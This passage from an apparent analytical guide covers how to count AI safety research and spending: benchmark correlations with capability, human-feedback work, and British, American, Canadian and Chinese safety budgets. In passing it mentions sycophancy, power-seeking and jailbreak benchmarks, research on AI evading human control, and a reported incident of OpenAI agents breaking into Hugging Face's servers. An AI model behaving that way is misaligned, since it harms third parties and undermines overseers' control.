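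A separate, older dispute concerns how much unlinked work is worth. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued for discounting it heavily, because alignment needs focused attention and people who are trying to do something else rarely help with its core problems. The commenter guessed that researchers in the effective altruism community, which funded much of the early field, had done about 70% of the work by value.

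If the tracker's 600 linked papers held 70% of the value and the other 1,700 held 30%, an average unlinked paper would be worth about 15% of a linked one. That large a gap rests on one person's guess, and a link is only a rough proxy for belonging to that community. Still, it shows that a discount for quality can be much larger than any plausible discount for relabeling. An analyst should keep the two discounts separate, because mediocre safety papers still count as safety research.

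### A test for safety benchmarks

A count of papers can't show whether the research made any model safer. For that, researchers often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If a model's score on a safety benchmark rises whenever the model becomes more capable, a company can train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues tested how far that was true of the benchmarks in common use in 2024. Their method has five steps:

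1. Collect the scores of *m* models on *b* capability benchmarks in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, and 26 chat models.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores are more spread out.
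3. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is the set of weights, one per benchmark, that spreads the models' weighted totals out as much as possible when the squares of the weights add up to 1.
4. Multiply each model's rescaled scores by the weights and add them up. The result, (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ, is the capability score of model *i*.
5. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, turned round if necessary so that higher means safer. Then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

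The third step is easiest to see with two benchmarks. If their scores tend to rise together, both get the same weight, 1/√2. A model that is 1.2 standard deviations above average on one and 0.8 on the other then has a capability score of (1.2 + 0.8)/√2, or about 1.4. With 12 benchmarks, the ones that best separate strong models from weak ones get the most weight.

The method only makes sense if scores on the capability benchmarks are strongly correlated. For the chat models, the first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores, which is about what one would expect from the average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of benchmarks. If every pair of the 12 benchmarks correlated at exactly that level, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%.

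This example of the last step uses five models, with the capability scores that Ren and colleagues gave them, and two invented safety benchmarks.

| Model | Capability score | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 | 71 | 55 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 | 74 | 62 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 | 60 | 80 |
| Gemma-1.1 2B | −4.07 | 52 | 49 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 | 41 | 58 |

With *n* models and no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. On benchmark A, only the top two models swap ranks, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On benchmark B, the differences are −3, 0, 2, −1 and 2, so the squares sum to 18 and the correlation is 0.1. A developer could probably raise its score on A just by building a more capable model, but that wouldn't help much on B.

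### What Ren and colleagues found

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had high correlations with capability. They treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
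| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
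| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The negative numbers mean that more capable models did worse. That is almost inevitable for WMDP, since a model that knows more biology usually knows more dangerous biology. A developer couldn't use a WMDP score to present a bigger model as safer without also removing or blocking that knowledge.

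Training compute often predicted a model's safety score about as well as the model's capability score did. For TruthfulQA, the correlation between training compute and score was 0.83. TruthfulQA therefore mostly ranked chat models by their general accuracy and training compute.

A benchmark's topic is a poor guide to which group it belongs in. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In the ambiguous half, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and scores had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. In the other half, the passage does contain the answer, and the correlation was 0.77. BBQ's creators meant the second half as a comparison for the first, but Google DeepMind reported that half among the safety results for its Gemma models.

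The choice of formula can matter just as much, as Ren and colleagues found for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, adds the average of *p*(1 − *p*) to the calibration error, where *p* is the chance of being right at a given level of confidence. That average is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

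### Tests on newer models

These correlations are out of date because they come from 2023 and 2024 models, and developers have since changed how they train for both capability and safety. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post presenting the paper, Ren's group warned that correlations would change. TruthfulQA scores had seemed less tied to scale in weaker models, and the group thought sycophancy might also become more tied to scale as models improved.

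The closest newer test broadly supports them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks whose results were unreliable or didn't separate the models well, and grouped the rest by the concept each is supposed to measure. In several groups, including ethics, bias and privacy, the safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though for privacy the correlation with capability was negative. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

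Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were an exception. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A single scale of general ability could not produce that pattern, but we would expect it if some models are more cautious than others.

Desai and colleagues also devised a relabeling statistic for benchmarks, which doesn't measure their creators' intent. They take a benchmark's average correlation with tests of another concept, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtract its average correlation with tests of the concept it is labeled as measuring. A positive result suggests that the benchmark is mislabeled. For accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ, the statistic was 0.15 when the other concept was reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. A model may answer a question about stereotypes wrongly because it is biased, or because it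 failed to notice that the passage doesn't contain the answer. For a test of over-refusal, the statistic was between −0.62 and −0.52 against three capability concepts, so its label fits.

Their results also showed that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and that format predicted similarity better than the concept being tested did. Two multiple-choice tests may therefore agree partly because some models are better at multiple choice, so a high correlation between a safety test and a capability test could come from their shared format.

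Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In an early set of seven models, those that completed fewer harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model draws from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The five models in the example above are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a benchmark.

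The answer also depended on how they scored the same test. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the correlation was only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised. A program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69 on R-Judge's official score and beat five of the 21 models. A researcher who reported only that score could show progress even if the models' judgement had not improved.

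Other recent findings vary. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a general measure of quality. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. No single correlation holds for "safety" in general, so an analyst using one should look for a recent figure for the specific benchmark and scoring rule.

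### What a high correlation means

If a benchmark tracks capability closely, a higher score on it can't show whether a new model is safer in particular or just more capable overall, so the score isn't good evidence of progress on safety. But the correlation is a poor reason to accuse the benchmark's creators of relabeling, because it doesn't show what they worked on before or why they built the test, and it depends on models that often didn't exist when they built it.

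A commenter under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* raised a more basic difficulty. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have usually done more safety work on them too. Suppose three successive models score 50, 60 and 70 on capability, and their developer doubles its safety training each time. If that training alone raises their safety scores from 40 to 55 to 70, safety and capability scores still have a perfect correlation of 1. An analyst who concluded that the benchmark measures only capability would dismiss the work that made the models safer. The commenter also pointed out that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing models with more safety training.

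One of Ren's co-authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal or permanent connection, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow. If a problem shrinks whenever models improve, safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. This argument is about the value of additional work, and it can hold even when everyone involved is honest and the problem is serious.

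A more useful way to judge a single project is to compare the same model with and without the new method. If the method raises a model's TruthfulQA score from 60 to 68 and leaves its capability scores unchanged, greater capability doesn't explain the gain, even though TruthfulQA scores correlate strongly with capability across models. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons can work, but they think researchers too easily abandon them once a benchmark becomes popular. An analyst can check whether a given paper includes such a comparison.

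A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79% score safety as a pass/fail rate without accounting for the severity of each failure. On such a test, a model that tells ten rude jokes can get the same score as one that gives ten people instructions for making a nerve agent.

### The dispute over human feedback

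Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the hardest case for someone counting safety research. Usually, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Researchers who worried about AI's long-term dangers helped develop the technique, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

Ren and colleagues argue that calling alignment to human preferences "safety" invites safety-washing. People prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to satisfy them rewards general competence. The preferences companies collect are often about business tasks such as summarising documents or completing code. Accordingly, scores on human-preference benchmarks correlate with capability, at 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers. Satisfying people can also do harm, as when a product exploits a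 craving that its users will later regret.

The usual reply is that what a model can do is different from what it tries to do. A very capable model might understand a request perfectly and still pursue some other goal, so making it safe requires some way of directing it. Human feedback is one way, since raters can reward a model for refusing to help with a poison as easily as for writing a clear summary. Even Delaney's narrow count of company papers includes a category called "enhancing human feedback", and he confirmed in a comment under the IAPS post that he had put one disputed paper there.

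Ren's numbers aren't enough to settle this, because they are about benchmarks for human preference, not the effects of training on human preferences. A benchmark may miss the rare, dangerous cases that worry safety researchers, whether or not the technique helps with them. Ren and colleagues concede that current benchmarks don't capture such cases well, though they count this against alignment as its researchers now measure it.

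*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* expresses hope for training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that every stronger model is also safer. This further complicates the paper's test. If human feedback tied the handling of harmful requests to capability, the correlation between capability and safety would rise, so a high correlation could be a sign that safety research had worked. A co-author wrote in the comments that human feedback might be expected to have this effect on truthfulness and toxicity, but that the differences they saw between base models and chat models were smaller and less consistent than they had expected.

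Some side effects of turning a base model into a chat model are bad. The chat models' calibration error was 11.5% higher on average than the base models', so their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. Sycophancy, which people often blame on human feedback, grew with capability at almost the same rate in base models as in chat models. Developers also use other methods to make chat models, so neither result isolates the effect of human feedback.

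Some people who care most about catastrophe would give this work partial credit. In *PSA*, a LessWrong post arguing that almost nobody works on alignment, Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) separate "production alignment", making current models behave well, from attempts to align much more capable ones. They allow that some production alignment work may help align more capable models, and note that many researchers hope to use well-behaved current models to help align later ones.

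It therefore seems better to classify human-feedback work by task than to accept or reject all of it. Suppose ten people in a university group do this work. Six try to make answers more helpful, two study how a model learns to flatter its raters, and two look for ways to supervise a model on problems its raters can't solve. A strict count would include the last four if their tests can distinguish a safer model from one that is only more capable.

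## Check a government's safety budget

Governments have to publish budgets and accounts, so public money for AI safety should be easier to check than company spending. However, ministers often announce the same money more than once, or several years of it at a time, and the accounts come out long after the headlines. An analyst should ask four questions about any public figure:

1. What stage has the money reached? Between the announcement and the outlay there is usually an appropriation, which is a legislature's legal permission to spend. British accounts call outlays "outturn".
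2. Which years does it cover? A four-year total looks four times as large as the annual budget it consists of.
3. Is it new? The analyst can compare it with what the same work received the year before.
4. What does the programme fund? Its title may be much narrower or broader than its contents.

### Britain's £100 million

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. At first the government said the money would build national AI capability and help the economy adopt safe AI. By the autumn the Foundation Model Taskforce was focusing on the risks of the most advanced models, and ministers were saying that Britain was investing more in AI safety than any other country. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

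An analyst who read only the April announcement might have dismissed most of the £100 million as industrial policy and missed one of the world's largest public AI safety programmes. Recording the full amount as 2023 spending would also have been wrong, because a new team that is still hiring can hardly spend that much in a few months. The institute took over the taskforce's work, so adding the £100 million to the institute's early budgets risks counting some of it twice.

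The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department until 2026, gave it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. DSIT described this as "continued investment", so it wasn't new money. For the next four years, DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year "to maintain current operations". That is a 9% cut in cash terms, or about 16% in real terms by 2029/30 if prices rise by 2% a year.

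Yet DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* includes those four years of funding, which total £240 million. The headline is fair because the research budget as a whole is growing, but a reader could easily assume that the institute's budget, which was about to shrink, was growing too. Earlier in 2025 the government had included the same £240 million in a £2 billion settlement for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Someone who added the two announcements together would count the money twice and get £480 million.

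These figures are also plans, and DSIT warned that they would not necessarily match actual spending. The National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) reports that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year, about eleven times the institute's annual budget. The institute may have spent its full budget, but an underspend of that size is a good reason not to treat planned spending as money spent.

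### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces the money in a sentence that gives no period. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it all came in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million. The Chancellor was due to announce the package again in his Budget the following week, so a table with an entry for each announcement would count the £120 million twice.

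Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) covered the package as a whole, which came to around £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the individual items and got £621 million, of which £415 million was for four security programmes:

| Programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
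| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

The institute gets 19% of the itemised total. Much of the rest pays for using AI against other threats. The biosecurity money, for instance, includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The laboratory could save lives if someone used AI to design a pathogen, but it would be just as useful in an ordinary epidemic, so its work is dual-purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are not public money, and they are as hard to value as OpenAI's cyberdefence pledge.

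Ministers sometimes answer questions about security by citing much larger sums. In a House of Lords exchange on AI and national security, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister cited £1.6 billion for "sovereign AI capabilities", made up of £500 million to invest in British AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. The minister didn't call it safety spending, but someone searching the debate for a figure on AI security would find this one, which is 27 times the institute's planned annual budget.

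### What the new British name changed

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. DSIT (2025) called the change a "reset" in its press release. But UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change".

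Some of the institute's work did change. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose subjects include the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quotes the government as saying that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and contrasts this with the institute's wider remit in 2023. Kyle's assurance could still be mostly accurate if the institute had been doing little work on bias.

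Research on loss of control, which matters most to readers worried about catastrophe, continued after the change. In a written statement that month, the government accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A year later, the AI minister told Parliament that the institute was studying capabilities that could help AI evade human control and models' tendency to take misaligned actions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute also supports the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for research. Several funders contribute to that project, so an analyst should not add the full amount to the institute's budget.

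The AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises the industry, interpreted the renaming differently. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, it took the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. Helping the armed forces adopt AI would not be core safety work, though testing whether a military system is reliable might be. An analyst would need the UK institute's budget broken down by team to find out how much of each it does.

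The new name can affect a time series even if the total budget stays the same. Suppose the institute had £66 million in each of two years and spent £60 million of it each year on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Suppose it spent the other £6 million on bias in the first year and on criminal misuse in the second.

| What the analyst counts | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Core safety work | £60 million | £60 million |
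| Core safety work and bias | £66 million | £60 million |
| Everything the institute does | £66 million | £66 million |
| Anything called "AI Safety Institute" | £66 million | £0 |

The last row shows the opposite of relabeling, because safety work disappears from the count when it loses the word "safety". A reorganisation can have a similar effect. In July 2026 the new government disbanded DSIT, and the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly reported that peers were worried about the transition. Anyone tracking the institute's funding through DSIT's accounts will lose track of it in 2026/27 unless they switch to the new department's accounts.

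### America's small centre

The American government has twice renamed its AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches an order President Trump signed on 29 September, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name* notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Analysts who search federal budgets for "artificial intelligence" may soon miss programmes that have only changed their names.

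The centre's budget is small, whatever the centre is called. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That ratio fits Britain's £60 million a year, or about $80 million, before October's addition. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) put the centre's budget at $11 million and said the president had requested $28 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

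The $28 million is a request, and Congress decides how much to appropriate. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to authorise funding for the centre. In the American system, authorisation allows Congress to fund a programme later but provides no money itself, so an authorised amount belongs in a table of announcements. Even appropriated money can take a long time to be spent. In mid-June, more than eight months into fiscal 2026, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for that year's money.

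NIST would spend the $28 million on both safety and trade policy. The centre would test commercial systems for cybersecurity risks and for chemical and biological threats, which is core safety work. It would also analyse leading Chinese models and promote the worldwide adoption of American AI to help the country dominate the market. Gates and Szakal don't say how much would go to each aim, so a cautious analyst would record the requested $17 million increase as partly for safety.

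NIST's overall budget is a poor guide to what the centre gets. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* reports that the agency's research account rose by $392 million in fiscal 2026, but Gates and Szakal show that $405 million of the account was for projects chosen by members of Congress. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell by $13 million.

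The centre's budget also reveals little about what it produces. The Associated Press reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and that the White House has asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials were to move there. If they keep testing models there, the centre's headcount will fall by three with no loss of safety work. Critics are more worried that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, which would make its work less useful without changing its budget.

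### "Trustworthy AI" in federal research reports

The federal report *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence R&D* contains a much larger American figure, $3.1 billion. According to ExecutiveGov, this is a request for AI research in general, made up of $1.9 billion for "Core AI" and $1.2 billion for an "AI Crosscut". The report's title could lead readers to mistake the whole sum for safety spending.

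NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, defines Core AI as investments whose primary emphasis is AI research, and the crosscut as investments whose primary emphasis is elsewhere. A project that uses AI to study crop disease, for example, could belong in the crosscut. Separating the two is good accounting because it stops agencies from presenting everything that involves AI as AI research. But "Core" doesn't refer to safety work, and neither category separates work that makes AI safer from work that makes it more capable.

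| What the American total includes | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| The centre at NIST | $10 million to $11 million | Allocation, fiscal 2026 |
| NIST's AI research and measurement | At least $55 million | Congressional direction, fiscal 2026 |
| Core AI research | $1.9 billion | Request, apparently fiscal 2025 |
| Core AI research and the crosscut | $3.1 billion | Request, apparently fiscal 2025 |

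The largest total is about 280 times the smallest. The first two rows come from the same spending agreement, in which Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and up to $10 million to the centre. An analyst should check whether the $55 million already includes the $10 million before adding them.

The true figure for American safety research is certainly above $11 million, because other agencies also fund some. The National Science Foundation, for example, has a $20 million programme for safe learning-enabled systems. The figure must also be far below $3.1 billion, because the federal research strategy that the report follows has nine priorities, and only one is the safety and security of AI systems. Nothing suggests that agencies spend equally on each priority, so dividing $3.1 billion by nine, which gives $344 million, would be a guess.

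This range matters for Britain's claim to lead the world. Britain's institute was spending about eight times as much as its American counterpart in 2026. Britain would be far behind if its institute were compared with all "trustworthy" American research, but only because the American total includes research that has little to do with safety. Ministers' claim about spending looks right for dedicated institutes, at least against the United States. British officials have since moved to a claim that is harder to check. DSIT (2026) calls the institute "the leading government capability in the world" for research on AI safety and security, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. The 2025 bottom-up count had only 50 FTE there, so outsiders may have been undercounting its staff.

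### Canada and China

Canada is a simpler case because its government stated the period from the start. In its 2024 budget, the government promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, as part of a C$2.4 billion package that went mostly to computing power and industry. The institute's share is about 2% of the package and averages C$10 million a year. The government repeated the C$50 million figure when it launched the institute in November 2024, so an analyst who follows the news could count the same money twice.

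A Chinese government's AI safety budget is hard to check because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity) and *shipin anquan* (food safety), the first word shows which meaning applies. But *rengong zhineng anquan* ("artificial intelligence *anquan*") could refer to work on keeping AI under human control, protecting AI systems from hackers, or stopping chatbots from producing content that the government forbids.

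Suppose a Chinese ministry gives 100 million yuan to a programme for *rengong zhineng anquan*, with 60 million for network security, 30 million for content controls and 10 million for research on loss of control. An English table that translates the name as "AI safety" could make core safety work look ten times as large as it is. If the table says "AI security", an analyst might leave out the programme and miss the 10 million. Both translations are correct, and the ministry hasn't misled anyone. The analyst needs the call for proposals or a list of funded projects, in Chinese if possible.

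### The case for counting security and standards

Governments can reasonably object to a narrow count. A model that helps an amateur make a nerve agent is dangerous even if it does exactly what its user asks, and preventing that is security work. Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the British institute's testing had found many vulnerabilities in AI models. The institute also had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, and the minister in the Lords said this had helped identify risks in advance. That work meets the definition of core safety work used here, regardless of the institute's name.

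Standards can reduce harm too, although they rarely look like safety research. The Associated Press compares the American centre with the federal agency that crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. A common test for dangerous capabilities could do something similar for AI, since companies can't easily choose the test that makes them look best if they all have to use the same one. But this depends on publishing the results, which the American centre has stopped doing.

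The argument is weaker for money that merely has "security" in its title. Investing in a British chip company may make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers, but it doesn't make any model less likely to cause harm. The British institute has also set a useful example on additionality. When it opened a grant fund in March 2025, it gave priority to projects that "would not be realised without this support", according to DSIT. An analyst could check whether the funded projects met that test.

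### What an honest table would show

An honest table would give each amount its stage and period, and say whether the money was new.

| Entry | Stage | Period | Amount | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce | Announced in 2023 | Several years | £100 million | Yes |
| British institute | Planned | 2025/26 | £66 million | No |
| British institute | Planned | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | No |
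| Addition to British institute | Announced in October 2026 | Not stated | £120 million | Yes |
| American centre | Allocated | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million to $11 million | Unclear |
| American centre | Requested | Fiscal 2027 | $28 million | $17 million of it |

Britain's planned spending for 2026/27 is £60 million, plus whatever part of the £120 million arrives before April 2027. Someone who ignored the middle columns could add up the British rows and report £526 million for AI safety instead.

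Calculating the institute's share of all public AI spending requires similar care. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts British public commitments to AI at $454 million in 2024. The institute's $80 million a year would be 18% of that, but the two figures cover different years, and the $454 million consists of contracts, while the institute's budget also pays salaries. The report's American total, $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, includes grants as well as contracts, so it isn't comparable to the British figure.

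None of the amounts in the table is actual spending. A reader can look for the British institute's spending in its department's accounts, but those often combine several programmes in one line. A member of Parliament can ask for a breakdown, as one did in January 2026 for a line in DSIT's accounts called "Deliver an ambitious industrial strategy". A week later, the minister's answer, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2026), listed what each programme had spent, including £146.027 million for the Met Office, the national weather service. A similar question could establish what the AI Security Institute spent in 2025/26.

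## Ask who could prove the figure wrong

Under Britain's ministerial code, a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign. A written parliamentary answer on spending is therefore better evidence than a press release from the same department, even when both give the same number. Some company figures are likewise better evidence than others. An analyst who can't check a figure directly can still ask who could contradict it and what the speaker would lose if someone did.

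| Where the figure appears | Who could contradict it | What a false figure could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | Hardly anyone, since it has no checkable content | Almost nothing |
| Blog post | Current and former staff | Embarrassment, occasionally a lawsuit |
| Survey answer | Staff, or anyone who compares it with earlier answers | A lower grade |
| Letter to lawmakers | Staff, or lawmakers who obtain documents | A hostile hearing, rarely a prosecution |
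| Securities filing | Investors' lawyers and regulators, who can demand records | Damages and fines |
| Audited account | An auditor who has seen the records | Damages and fines, for the auditor too |
| Sworn testimony | Opposing lawyers with documents | Prosecution for perjury |

This order is only a starting point, because a statement has to be specific before anyone can prove it false. A blog post that names 23 full-time interpretability researchers is better evidence than a filing that mentions "significant resources" for safety. A former colleague could quickly refute the blog post if it were wrong, but the filing's wording is too vague for even a court to refute.

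A blog post also puts a claim's wording and date on record, which let outsiders show that OpenAI had reworded its compute pledge. A survey such as the Future of Life Institute's has the advantage of putting the same question to every company, but a company can leave it blank.

Letters to lawmakers carry less legal risk than they appear to. Knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime, but for Congress the offence mainly covers administrative paperwork and formal investigations or reviews. OpenAI's 2024 reply about compute went to five senators who seem to have written on their own behalf, so the law probably didn't apply. A letter can also mislead by omission. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, Constantin (2026) reports that 20 House Democrats criticised OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter for leaving out two employees'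 warnings to executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing.

Auditors check financial statements, which usually contain no safety figure. An audited total for research spending does little more than set an upper limit on what a company spent on safety research. Testimony under oath is strong evidence only on the questions that lawyers asked. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes a former board member's testimony and a deposition by Ilya Sutskever, but the quoted passages are about Sam Altman's honesty and his return as chief executive, so they add nothing to the evidence on chips.

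### False statements to investors

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought newly registered shares sue if the registration statement contained "an untrue statement of a material fact" or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. Anthropic's prospectus is part of a registration statement, and Anthropic's liability depends on the text at the time the registration takes effect.

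Rule 10b-5, which dates from 1942, uses nearly the same words but applies to any statement made in connection with buying or selling securities. It can cover a blog post or an interview, and it can apply to a private company selling shares to investors. Plaintiffs must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Both could apply to a claim such as "300 of our employees do full-time safety research". The hard part would be proving materiality, meaning a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. Safety salaries may well be under 1% of a large developer's costs. But Anthropic has warned investors that employees might leave if they lost faith in its safety mission, and a plaintiff could cite that warning to argue that the number mattered. Courts usually dismiss vaguer claims, such as "safety is our priority",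 as puffery.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has already punished "AI washing", or making false claims about the use of AI. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying its findings. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in machine-learning models to choose investments, but it had built no such system. In January 2025 Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, settled over claims about its drive-through ordering system. That April the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised over $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were making them by hand.

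All these cases were about what a product could do, not about safety staff or compute. But the Nate case depends on who was doing the work, and an investigator would have to establish the same thing about a padded safety team.

### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is more directly about safety. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law firm DWT (2025) notes that the ban also covers large developers' statements about following their own published safety frameworks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (ETO, *California SB 53*, 2025).

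If a developer falsely claimed that it used a fifth of its compute to keep its models under human control, the claim would probably count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk. It would be harder to apply the law to a total for "safety staff" that includes content moderators, because the company could reply that it meant safety in general. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI reworded its pledge in 2024, before the law existed, so it could have broken the law only if it has repeated the pledge since January 2026.

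The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the fine equals roughly sixteen minutes of revenue. Bad publicity would probably deter a company of that size more than the fine.

Nobody seems to have used SB 53 to challenge a staff or compute figure. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law, but Fortune (2026) reports that the accusation concerned safeguards for a new model with high cybersecurity risk. Pho (2026) reports that the law also didn't cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

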